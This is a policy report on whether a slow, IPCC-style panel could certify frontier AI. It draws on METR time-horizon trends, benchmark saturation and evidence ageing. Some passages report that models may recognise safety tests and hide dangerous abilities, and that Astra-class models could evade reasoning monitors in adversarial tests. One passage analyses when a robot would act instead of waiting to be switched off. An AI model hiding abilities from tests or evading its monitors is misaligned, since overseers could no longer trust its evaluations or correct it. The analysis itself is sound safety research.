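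No international panel certifies AI yet, so any claim about who would delay one is an inference. Who would gain from delay depends on what happens if the panel fails to agree. Under the *Statement on Superintelligence*, the ban on superintelligence would stay in place. The countries without a leading AI developer, nearly all of them, might then gain from delay because the leaders could not pull further ahead during the ban. A company might also gain if it expected a rival to be ready first. A government that thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence would have a principled reason to keep finding the evidence insufficient.

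If the panel instead had to agree that a system was dangerous before anyone could restrict it or the panel could withdraw its certificate, the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, would gain from delay. So would companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which would have no seat on an intergovernmental panel but could lobby governments that did.

In either case, the stalling governments could make the same argument as Kenya. Few countries have officials who can evaluate a frontier model, and most would really need more time to review a long technical report about one. The panel would have trouble telling their requests from those of a government that only wanted to delay the decision.

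## How far frontier AI moves during one assessment

Working Group I took 51 months to scope, write and publish its part of AR6. AI progress over such a period is hard to measure because researchers have no agreed unit for it. They most often cite the time horizon, a measure introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The length of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI model then attempts every task six times. METR plots the model's success against the human times and fits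 a curve that falls from near 100% on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, though models usually finish them much faster. METR compares models with a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and it uses self-contained tasks that a program can mark. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do whatever an experienced employee does in two hours. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on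 the rest.

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The first five rows of this table come from that exercise, and METR added the last two models to its chart later.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3.6 hours |
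| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The margins of error are wide: the range for Opus 4.5 was under three hours to about twelve. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, so the January values for the newer models are a little high.

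When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. If a model succeeds on nearly every task, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), retelling a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but that models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

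### Three doubling times from one chart

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. The January 2026 exercise gave doubling times of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. People quote these as competing figures of seven, four and three months, but they come from overlapping data and differ mainly in the start date of the trend line. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of a little over three at the seven-month rate, eight at the four-month rate, and about 17 at the 89-day rate.

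The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, it was 165 days since 2023. With the new tasks, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% and one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which made the trend steeper. An assessment panel would have good reason to use more than one rate. The 89-day figure covers less than two years of models, so doubling times of four and seven months are more cautious choices for what follows.

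METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in tasks outside software, including self-driving and using a computer, although the horizons themselves were very different. Data for many of these domains are less robust than for software.

### Epoch's index and other yardsticks

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In September 2026, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first at 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol third at 162. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra 167 to 164.

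Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, Astra's two-point lead equalled less than two months of progress, so almost any new release from a rival could have overtaken it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that OpenAI replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Astra had been out for less than eleven weeks, and Anthropic had already released Fable 5.2. To certify the leading model of early September before it was replaced, a panel would have had to finish by mid-November.

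METR's measurements also lag behind releases, although each takes only a week or two of work. In August 2026 its chart still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

The ECI gives a rough check on the doubling time. Ramez Naam, a technology writer who thinks the usual charts exaggerate progress, notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months. A similar index tracked by OpenAI has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news story *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At that rate, the horizon would double every 3.7 months. Both estimates support the four-month figure, but the five-point rule comes from models that METR could still measure,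 and nobody knows whether it holds for newer ones.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, released about four months apart. Everyone had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

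Progress looks very different when measured by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text after its initial training, before developers train it further to reason or carry out tasks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the perplexity figures OpenAI published in late 2026 barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. They then improved greatly by GPT-6.2. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement. During nearly the same period, from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, METR's time horizon grew about ninetyfold. A panel that tracked only perplexity would have concluded at the end of 2025 that its evidence on GPT-4 was still current.

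### AI during AR6 and AR7

The IPCC's own calendar shows what such delays would have meant without any extrapolation.

| IPCC step | Date | AI at about the same time |
|---|---|---|
| AR6 begins | Oct 2015 | AlphaGo beats the European Go champion |
| Experts draft the AR6 outlines | May 2017 | A month later, Google researchers publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models |
| Reviewers receive Working Group I's first draft | Apr 2019 | GPT-2, two months old, writes passable paragraphs |
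| Authors start the final draft | Jun 2020 | OpenAI begins selling access to GPT-3 |
| Working Group I reports | Aug 2021 | OpenAI offers testers Codex, a model that writes code |
| AR6 synthesis report | Mar 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| AR7 begins | Jul 2023 | GPT-4 still leads |
| IPCC selects AR7's authors | Aug 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 |
| Addis Ababa session breaks up without a timetable | Oct 2026 | GPT-6 Astra is six weeks old |

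An AI panel that followed the AR6 calendar would have begun before the transformer existed. Governments would have approved its outline three months after the transformer paper, when hardly anyone expected language models to become the main subject of AI safety. Report authors could have added language models later within the existing chapters, but the outline would have been 47 months old when the first report came out.

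The comparison is more direct for AR7 because METR measured models throughout the cycle. GPT-4, the leading model when the cycle began, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. By May 2026, when the IPCC still had no timetable for AR7, the figure was at least 16 hours, more than 270 times as long, or eight doublings.

### How old the evidence gets

Evidence age is the time between a report's literature cut-off and the day someone relies on it. If a report appears L months after its cut-off and the next one appears T months after that, its evidence age is L months at publication and L + T months when the next report replaces it. For someone who consults it on a random day in between, the evidence age is on average L + T/2 months.

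For AR6 Working Group I, L was 6 months, from the literature cutoff at the end of January 2021 to approval in August. The next physical science report is likely in May 2028, so T is 81 months and the oldest evidence age, L + T, is 87 months. The 1.5°C special report stopped taking new studies five months before its approval, so L was 5 months. Special reports have no regular successors, but a panel writing them back to back at the same pace would need 24 months for each.

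The first International AI Safety Report is a good model for a yearly report, where T is 12. It came out about two months after writing ended, so L is 2. The half-yearly row assumes that an update takes a month to publish.

The last two columns show how many times longer the time horizon would become between the cut-off and the day before replacement if it kept doubling every four or seven months.

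| Report | L | T | L + T | Growth at 4 months | Growth at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR6 Working Group I | 6 | 81 | 87 | 3.5 million times | 5,500 times |
| Special reports, back to back | 5 | 24 | 29 | 152 times | 18 times |
| Yearly report | 2 | 12 | 14 | 11 times | 4 times |
| Half-yearly update | 1 | 6 | 7 | 3.4 times | 2 times |

When a report follows the IPCC's schedule, nearly all of the ageing happens after publication. The report can include new studies until six months before it appears, so it is fairly up to date when published, however long the drafting took. Halving that six-month gap (L) would shorten the oldest evidence age, 87 months, by three months, while halving the time between reports (T) would shorten it by 40. With a half-yearly update, each extra month of review matters more because it adds a seventh to the oldest evidence age.

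The table also understates the age of the panel's evidence, because it counts from the cut-off and researchers tested the models before then. If six months typically pass between testing a model and a journal accepting the study, the evidence in the half-yearly update would be seven months old when it came out and 13 months old just before the next one.

### Why the long extrapolations are only illustrations

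AR5 took 79 months from start to synthesis report, long enough for about 20 doublings if each takes four months, or 11 if each takes seven. The 1.5°C report took 24 months from outline to approval, long enough for 6 doublings (a 64-fold increase) at the faster rate or 3.4 (11-fold) at the slower one. One year is long enough for 3 doublings (8-fold) or 1.7 (a little over 3-fold).

Extending this trend by a year or two is reasonable, though the projection could easily be wrong. The 79-month figures are not forecasts. Starting from 16 hours, 79 months at the four-month doubling rate would give a horizon of about 14 million hours, or about 7,000 working years for one person. At the seven-month rate it would be about 20 working years. It is unclear what a single 7,000-year task would be, nobody could time a person on it, and the three-month difference in doubling time changes the result by a factor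 of about 350.

The data also can't show when growth will level off. METR finds that an exponential fits its data better than a straight line, but notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential too. If you fit an S-shaped curve to early data, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the level at which growth will stop.

Even without a ceiling, equal multiples of task length may not be equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose almost steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.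 Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more generally that AI has no scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same rise in temperature. If he is right, "20 doublings" describes performance on METR's tasks, and a regulator could learn little from it about how much more capable the models would be.

Extrapolated at either rate, the horizon still grows enormously over an IPCC cycle. The rate matters more for a yearly report, because the horizon grows elevenfold by the next edition if it doubles every four months, but only fourfold if it doubles every seven.

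### Evidence that progress is slower than it looks

Naam objects that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on how often their agents succeed at real research tasks from staff. The agents succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he adjusted for flawed tasks and tools, and about nine minutes long at Google. METR horizons estimated from ECI scores were 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long newcomers take, and they could need up to ten times as long as someone who knows the project. That would not account for all of it.

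Others also find that models do worse outside tidy tests. Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own work, and none, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In METR's November tests, staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

For a panel worried about old evidence, though, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is widening. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months if performance doubles every four months. If real-world performance stayed 20 months behind the benchmarks, it would still double every four months, and reports about it would go out of date as fast as reports about the benchmarks.

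Naam argues that the gap is widening. In September he read OpenAI's figures as flat. In the longer series OpenAI published in November, he finds growth between June and October, but far slower than predicted by the METR trend or *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. If he is right, the 80% horizon on real research work takes much longer than seven months to double.

The same OpenAI data show faster progress at lower success rates. In March its agents completed 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 13% of those that would take four to eight. By November the figures were 46% and 35%. The agents were therefore doing better on the longer tasks than they had on tasks half as long in March, which means that the task length they could handle at that success rate had more than doubled in about eight months. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks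 they hand over as the models improved. Success also varied widely by type of task, from 79% of requests to monitor model training to only 25% of those to write code for running models. A certifier would probably care more about Naam's 80% figure when judging whether people can rely on a system, and more about the lower rates when judging the risk of misuse, since an attacker can try again.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

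Anthropic has committed to extra security and monitoring once its models speed up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In an August 2026 risk report, it said it did not believe its models had reached that point, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI). Anthropic is well placed to judge, and its finding was some reassurance that the trend was not about to steepen.

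Anthropic also invited METR to check, and four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. These findings put Anthropic's August view in serious doubt within three months.

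The November finding also has weaknesses. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that a sceptic thought the report was "missing too much", and that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in its comparison years. Naam thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. METR is confident that the acceleration is not largely due to faster growth in computing power.

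Unreleased models also affect the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Rodriguez says three of them are better than anything the public has seen. A panel limited to published work would not have known about them, so its evidence would have been older than its cut-off date suggested.

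Some forecasters expect the pace to fall. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had been rapidly increasing the computing power they use for reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and error, and could not keep doing so once this training took up a sizeable share of their budgets. Little sign of a slowdown had appeared by November 2026. METR saw no major obstacle to progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and was not confident. The forecast could still prove right in 2027.

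### What a much slower trend would change

If the sceptics are right, the time horizon doubles only every 24 months rather than every four. By its last day, a yearly report would then be about half a doubling behind, with horizons 1.5 times as long as at its cut-off. Back-to-back special reports would be 1.2 doublings behind (2.3 times), and a report on Working Group I's schedule 3.6 doublings (12 times). At this rate, the special report becomes a plausible model. The full assessment remains a poor one, although a panel could at least try to allow for a twelvefold change in advance.

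For a report never to fall more than one doubling behind, the horizon would have to take at least L + T months to double. That is 14 months for a yearly report, 29 for special reports written back to back, and 87 for a report on the IPCC's schedule, which is about 12 times the seven months in METR's trend. The limit of one doubling is arbitrary, but even with a limit of three, the horizon would still have to take at least 29 months to double for a report on the IPCC's schedule.

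If AI research speeds up instead, and the doubling time falls from four months to two, even a half-yearly update would be 3.5 doublings behind by the time the next one replaced it. A yearly report falls equally far behind at the four-month rate.

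## Which safety findings go out of date and which last

Some findings in a report several doublings behind the frontier can still be right, and how long each one lasts depends on what it is about. A verdict on one model may be out of date within months, while some well-known tests and safety methods have held up for a little over a year. Claims about AI systems in general can last much longer, depending on how researchers word them. A mathematical proof stays true, though it may no longer apply to the systems that companies build.

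### Verdicts on single models

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and withdrew its main versions from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after confirming the withdrawal two weeks earlier (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-5.1 lasted only four months, from November until 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4.5, were due to last about 16 months each, according to dates in The Decoder. Other companies could still build on some retired models through OpenAI's programming interface, so a finding about GPT-5.1 still mattered to some of them after March.

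A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and a lighter version, GPT-5.5 Instant, in May (Quartz, 2026). Within weeks it had changed how GPT-5.5 Instant writes and removed one of its features. Those changes probably made no difference to safety, but anyone who tested GPT-5.5 Instant in early May tested a slightly different version from the one people were using in June.

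Going out of date is a serious problem for expensive safety research. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI helps untrained people do the laboratory work involved in making a virus, which tests of a model's own knowledge can't settle. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks such as growing human cells. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to use only the internet and let the other half also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

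Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%), but the difference just missed statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through each task before failing. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They had planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people completed the core tasks, the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

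The team published on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session, which is quick for a randomised trial. Five days earlier, OpenAI had removed two of the trial's models, GPT-5 and o4-mini, from ChatGPT. That month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon about six times as long as o3's. The researchers had tried to keep up by adding models during the trial, but only about two weeks remained when they added GPT-5 and about four days when they added Claude Opus 4.1. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for the frontier, and conclude that biosecurity policy "cannot be a static determination based on current models".

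One of the trial's findings will last longer than the rest because it concerns how hard laboratory work is for beginners without AI, and new models don't change that. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the people without AI would complete the core tasks, nearly twice the share that did.

Most published research is further behind than this. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. On Epoch's capabilities index, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time, or about nine months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. By the day of publication, the gap to the best model was 14.84 points, or a little over a year. Few papers give the date of their tests, so the researchers usually assumed six months before publication.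 In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the gap was only 3.5 points, so the true figure for the whole literature may be smaller. But under every assumption they tried, the gap grew on average from year to year, although it dipped in 2024.

By the end of its run as the current edition, a yearly report that relied on typical papers would describe models more than two years behind the frontier, because the papers would already be a year behind and the report would age another 14 months. (The International AI Safety Report also uses preprints and companies' own documents, which are more recent.) Readers might not notice, because about half the abstracts present their conclusions as findings about "AI" rather than about the model tested. Only 21% of the full papers on models that can reason before answering disclose whether the researchers had switched reasoning on.

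A panel that prefers the most rigorous studies might rely on evidence about even older models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 publications and found that the average age of the newest model a study named rose from about four months in early 2023 to 18 in mid-2026. The median was 21 months in randomised trials and three in preprints. The researchers attribute this lag to the choice of model rather than the slowness of trials, because 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had discontinued, and trials of current families lagged no more than other studies.

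That explanation is doubtful. A trial that began with GPT-3.5 in 2023, when many people used it, and reported in 2025 would fall in the discontinued group because it was slow. The comparison among current families also rests on only 22 trials. But researchers can address the problem, for example by adding new models to a running trial, as Hong and colleagues did. This makes it harder to say which model the result applies to.

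### Tests that stop working

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, came out in August 2024, and developers routinely quoted their models' scores on it. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped to create it, stopped using it. OpenAI had audited 138 of the problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

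Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 exceptionally hard mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated. The test had lasted 14 months, and SWE-bench Verified had lasted 18. The IPCC's 1.5°C special report took 24 months from outline to approval, so if a panel on that schedule had included either test in its outline, the test would have gone out of date before the report was published.

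Scores on other tests are also rising quickly. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions that its makers chose to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, it rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. The panel points out that a test on which every model scores almost perfectly can't distinguish a very capable model from a better one.

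Saturation does little harm to older findings. If a model scored 5% on Tier 4 in 2025, that result still stands after Astra scored 97.6%, and anyone looking at the chart can see that the test has little room left to measure progress. Faulty marking is worse because it casts doubt on results that people have already relied on. On SWE-bench Verified, faulty marking made models look worse than they were, while leaked problems made them look better. A report that quoted those scores would need correcting, however recent it was.

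Safety tests can fail without any visible sign. The UN panel warns that models may detect when they are being tested, and that such a model could behave well, or hide a dangerous ability, until the test is over. A mathematics test that is becoming unreliable produces suspiciously high scores, but a safety test that models have learned to recognise produces the good results its designers hoped for. A certifier would have to keep checking the test as well as the models.

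### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers use monitors, often other AI models, to check this text for signs that a model is about to do something it shouldn't. This method depends on models needing to write out difficult steps, in words that mean what they appear to mean.

In mid-2025 OpenAI researchers and others described monitoring a model's written reasoning as valuable but "fragile" in a paper, according to Gizmodo. In July 2026 the UN panel still described the method as promising, provided that the written reasoning was faithful and readable. Two months later, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could follow GPT-6 Astra's reasoning compared with that of earlier models. It also said that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

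OpenAI qualified this by saying that its evidence came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules in its overall testing. Outsiders can't easily check either statement. The admission is easier to believe than the reassurance, since a company gains little by exaggerating a weakness in its own product.

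The model's design matters here as well as its ability. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its working through the same layers repeatedly before it writes anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

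A developer can weaken a safety method by adopting a more efficient design, and might do so without any increase in capability, so a panel could not have used capability trends to predict when this would happen. If a panel had endorsed the method without conditions in mid-2025, its finding would have been out of date in a little over a year. The finding would still have been right if it had said that the method works for models that reason in readable text and that developers should check that each new model does, though somebody would then have to check every new model.

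### Claims about AI agents in general

The UN panel writes that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" (an agent is an AI system that acts towards a goal with little supervision). This was true of the first agents built on language models and was still true in July 2026, many generations later. Only a new method that provides such a guarantee could refute the claim, not the release of a better model, and every expert in the field would hear about such a method. In UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment* (2026), Bengio, one of the panel's chairs, says that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as capabilities grow, where "currently" limits the claim to the present state of the science.

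The claim lasts partly because it leaves out how often and how badly agents disobey, which differ between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A government deciding whether to let hospitals use an agent would need to know how often it disobeys, and that figure would be out of date when the next model arrived.

General claims about what AI can't do are much less durable. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a paper that tests one cheap model without reasoning or tools, doesn't report which version it used, and concludes that language models fail at medical diagnosis. The first model to succeed would refute that conclusion. For the same reason, findings of danger tend to last longer than findings of safety. One case is enough to show that some agents have violated instructions, and no later model can undo it. But a claim that agents of a particular design follow instructions has to hold for every agent of that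 design, including those that nobody has built yet, so a single failure refutes it.

The difference between how long danger findings and safety findings last is especially large for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The developer can't recall the copies, so a finding that such a model is dangerous stays relevant for as long as people keep them. A finding that it is safe may last only until somebody retrains it, because the UN panel notes that retraining can remove a model's safeguards and that the developer has no way to see this or step in.

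### Theorems and their assumptions

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can correctly decide, for every computer program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has it or none does. The proof still holds, so nobody will ever build a checker that sorts all possible programs into safe and unsafe. But it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe, so a certifier can't use it to decide whether to approve one.

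More specific theorems are more informative, but they need more assumptions. An example comes from "The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to its owner. If it acts at once, its expected payoff is the average value of U. If it switches itself off, it gets zero. If it waits, its owner will allow the action when U is positive and switch the robot off when U is negative. Its expected payoff is then the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero, which is never less than the payoff from either alternative.

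If an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6, acting at once is worth 2 on average, switching off is worth 0, and waiting for the owner to decide is worth 5. A robot that shares its owner's goals will therefore leave the off switch alone, even without a rule requiring it.

The result depends on the owner knowing what is good for her. If she decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 5 − 8e, and the robot does better to act without asking once e exceeds 37.5%. The robot must also be unsure of U, because otherwise it gains nothing by waiting. The result also assumes that the robot maximises its owner's benefit, which is a poor description of how companies train language models.

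The theorem is still correct, but a regulator could apply it to a real system only after showing that the system meets its assumptions. A design change can mean that the system no longer meets them. For instance, a proof about transformers that use each layer once would not automatically cover a looped transformer, which reuses layers.

### Why climate findings last longer

Climate scientists have worked for more than four decades to estimate the long-run warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 1979 a panel led by the American meteorologist Jule Charney put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in AR5, 34 years later. In 2021 AR6 narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C by combining evidence from the physics of clouds and other feedbacks, from temperature records and from ancient climates.

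Carbon dioxide absorbed heat the same way in 2021 as in 1979. A good measurement from 1990 was still evidence about the same planet, so a slow assessment lost little by waiting and could combine new studies with old ones. Studies of GPT-4 don't build up into an estimate for Astra in this way. AI's closest equivalent to a constant may be the doubling time of the time horizon, but that depends on companies' spending and design choices.

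The contrast is weaker for Working Group III's reports on cutting emissions, which cover technologies such as solar power. The price of solar power has fallen enormously, so an old cost estimate can mislead in much the same way as an old benchmark score. The IPCC can tolerate outdated estimates because it doesn't issue permits.

### What a slow panel could state and what a permit would need

A panel that takes several years could still publish true and useful findings about AI if it worded them carefully. The middle column of the table gives examples, and the right-hand column lists what a certifier would have to establish on the same subject before anyone could rely on a permit.

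| Subject | A slow assessment could state | A permit would need |
|---|---|---|
| One model | In a 2025 trial, AI did not significantly raise the share of novices who completed the core laboratory tasks | The version now on sale gives novices no dangerous help |
| A test | Scores near 100% no longer separate the best models | This test can still detect the danger in this model |
| A safety method | Monitoring depends on reasoning that people can read | Monitors reliably catch this model's violations |
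| A class of systems | Nobody can guarantee that agents follow instructions | This system will follow instructions |
| A theorem | Under stated assumptions, a system will accept being switched off | This system meets the assumptions |

The findings in the middle column last because they are conditional, negative or tied to a specific date. Nearly everything in the right-hand column concerns one system as it is now, so it needs fresh evidence for each new version. A theorem doesn't remove that need, because checking whether its assumptions hold means assessing a particular model.

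The most durable finding available is that no guarantee of safety exists, which is a reason to keep the ban that the *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for. To lift the ban, scientists would need to find that such a guarantee does exist, and that finding would have to hold for the system a company then built.

A slow panel could write a safety standard for others to apply to AI models, setting out what developers have to show and which kinds of evidence count. But the tests in that standard would need replacing about every year and a half if SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath Tier 4 are typical, and someone would still have to inspect each new version of each model.

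## Whether a ban would give a slow assessment enough time

A slow panel's evidence goes out of date because companies keep improving their models while the panel deliberates. Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply that if nobody may develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, the systems under study will stay as they are, and the panel can take six years to write its report without falling behind.

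The reply holds only if the ban stops frontier AI from advancing, lasts at least as long as the assessment, and does less harm through delay than a hasty mistake would.

### Whether a ban would hold the frontier still

The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a ban only on superintelligence. Companies could keep releasing better models until one came close to it, so the panel would still have to assess frontier models that change about as fast as they do now.

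In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, propose something stricter. Their draft treaty forbids training runs of more than 10^24 computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

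Developers can train more capable systems over time even under a limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues assume, from a 2024 study, that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that anyone can download, took about four times the computing the treaty would allow. At that rate, a developer could have trained an equally capable model within the limit by about April 2026.

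Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds gains of 16 to 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the results are averaged. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The table shows how each rate would affect the treaty if it continued during a ban.

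| Efficiency gain per year | Source | Time until one chip can do the work of 16 | Gain over 51 months (the length of the Working Group I assessment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 30 months | about 110 times |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 14 months | about 18,000 times |
| 16 times | MIRI | 12 months | about 130,000 times |
| 60 times | MIRI | 8 months | about 36 million times |

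Even at the slowest rate, after two and a half years inspectors would have to track individual chips to get the assurance the 16-chip rule gave at the start.

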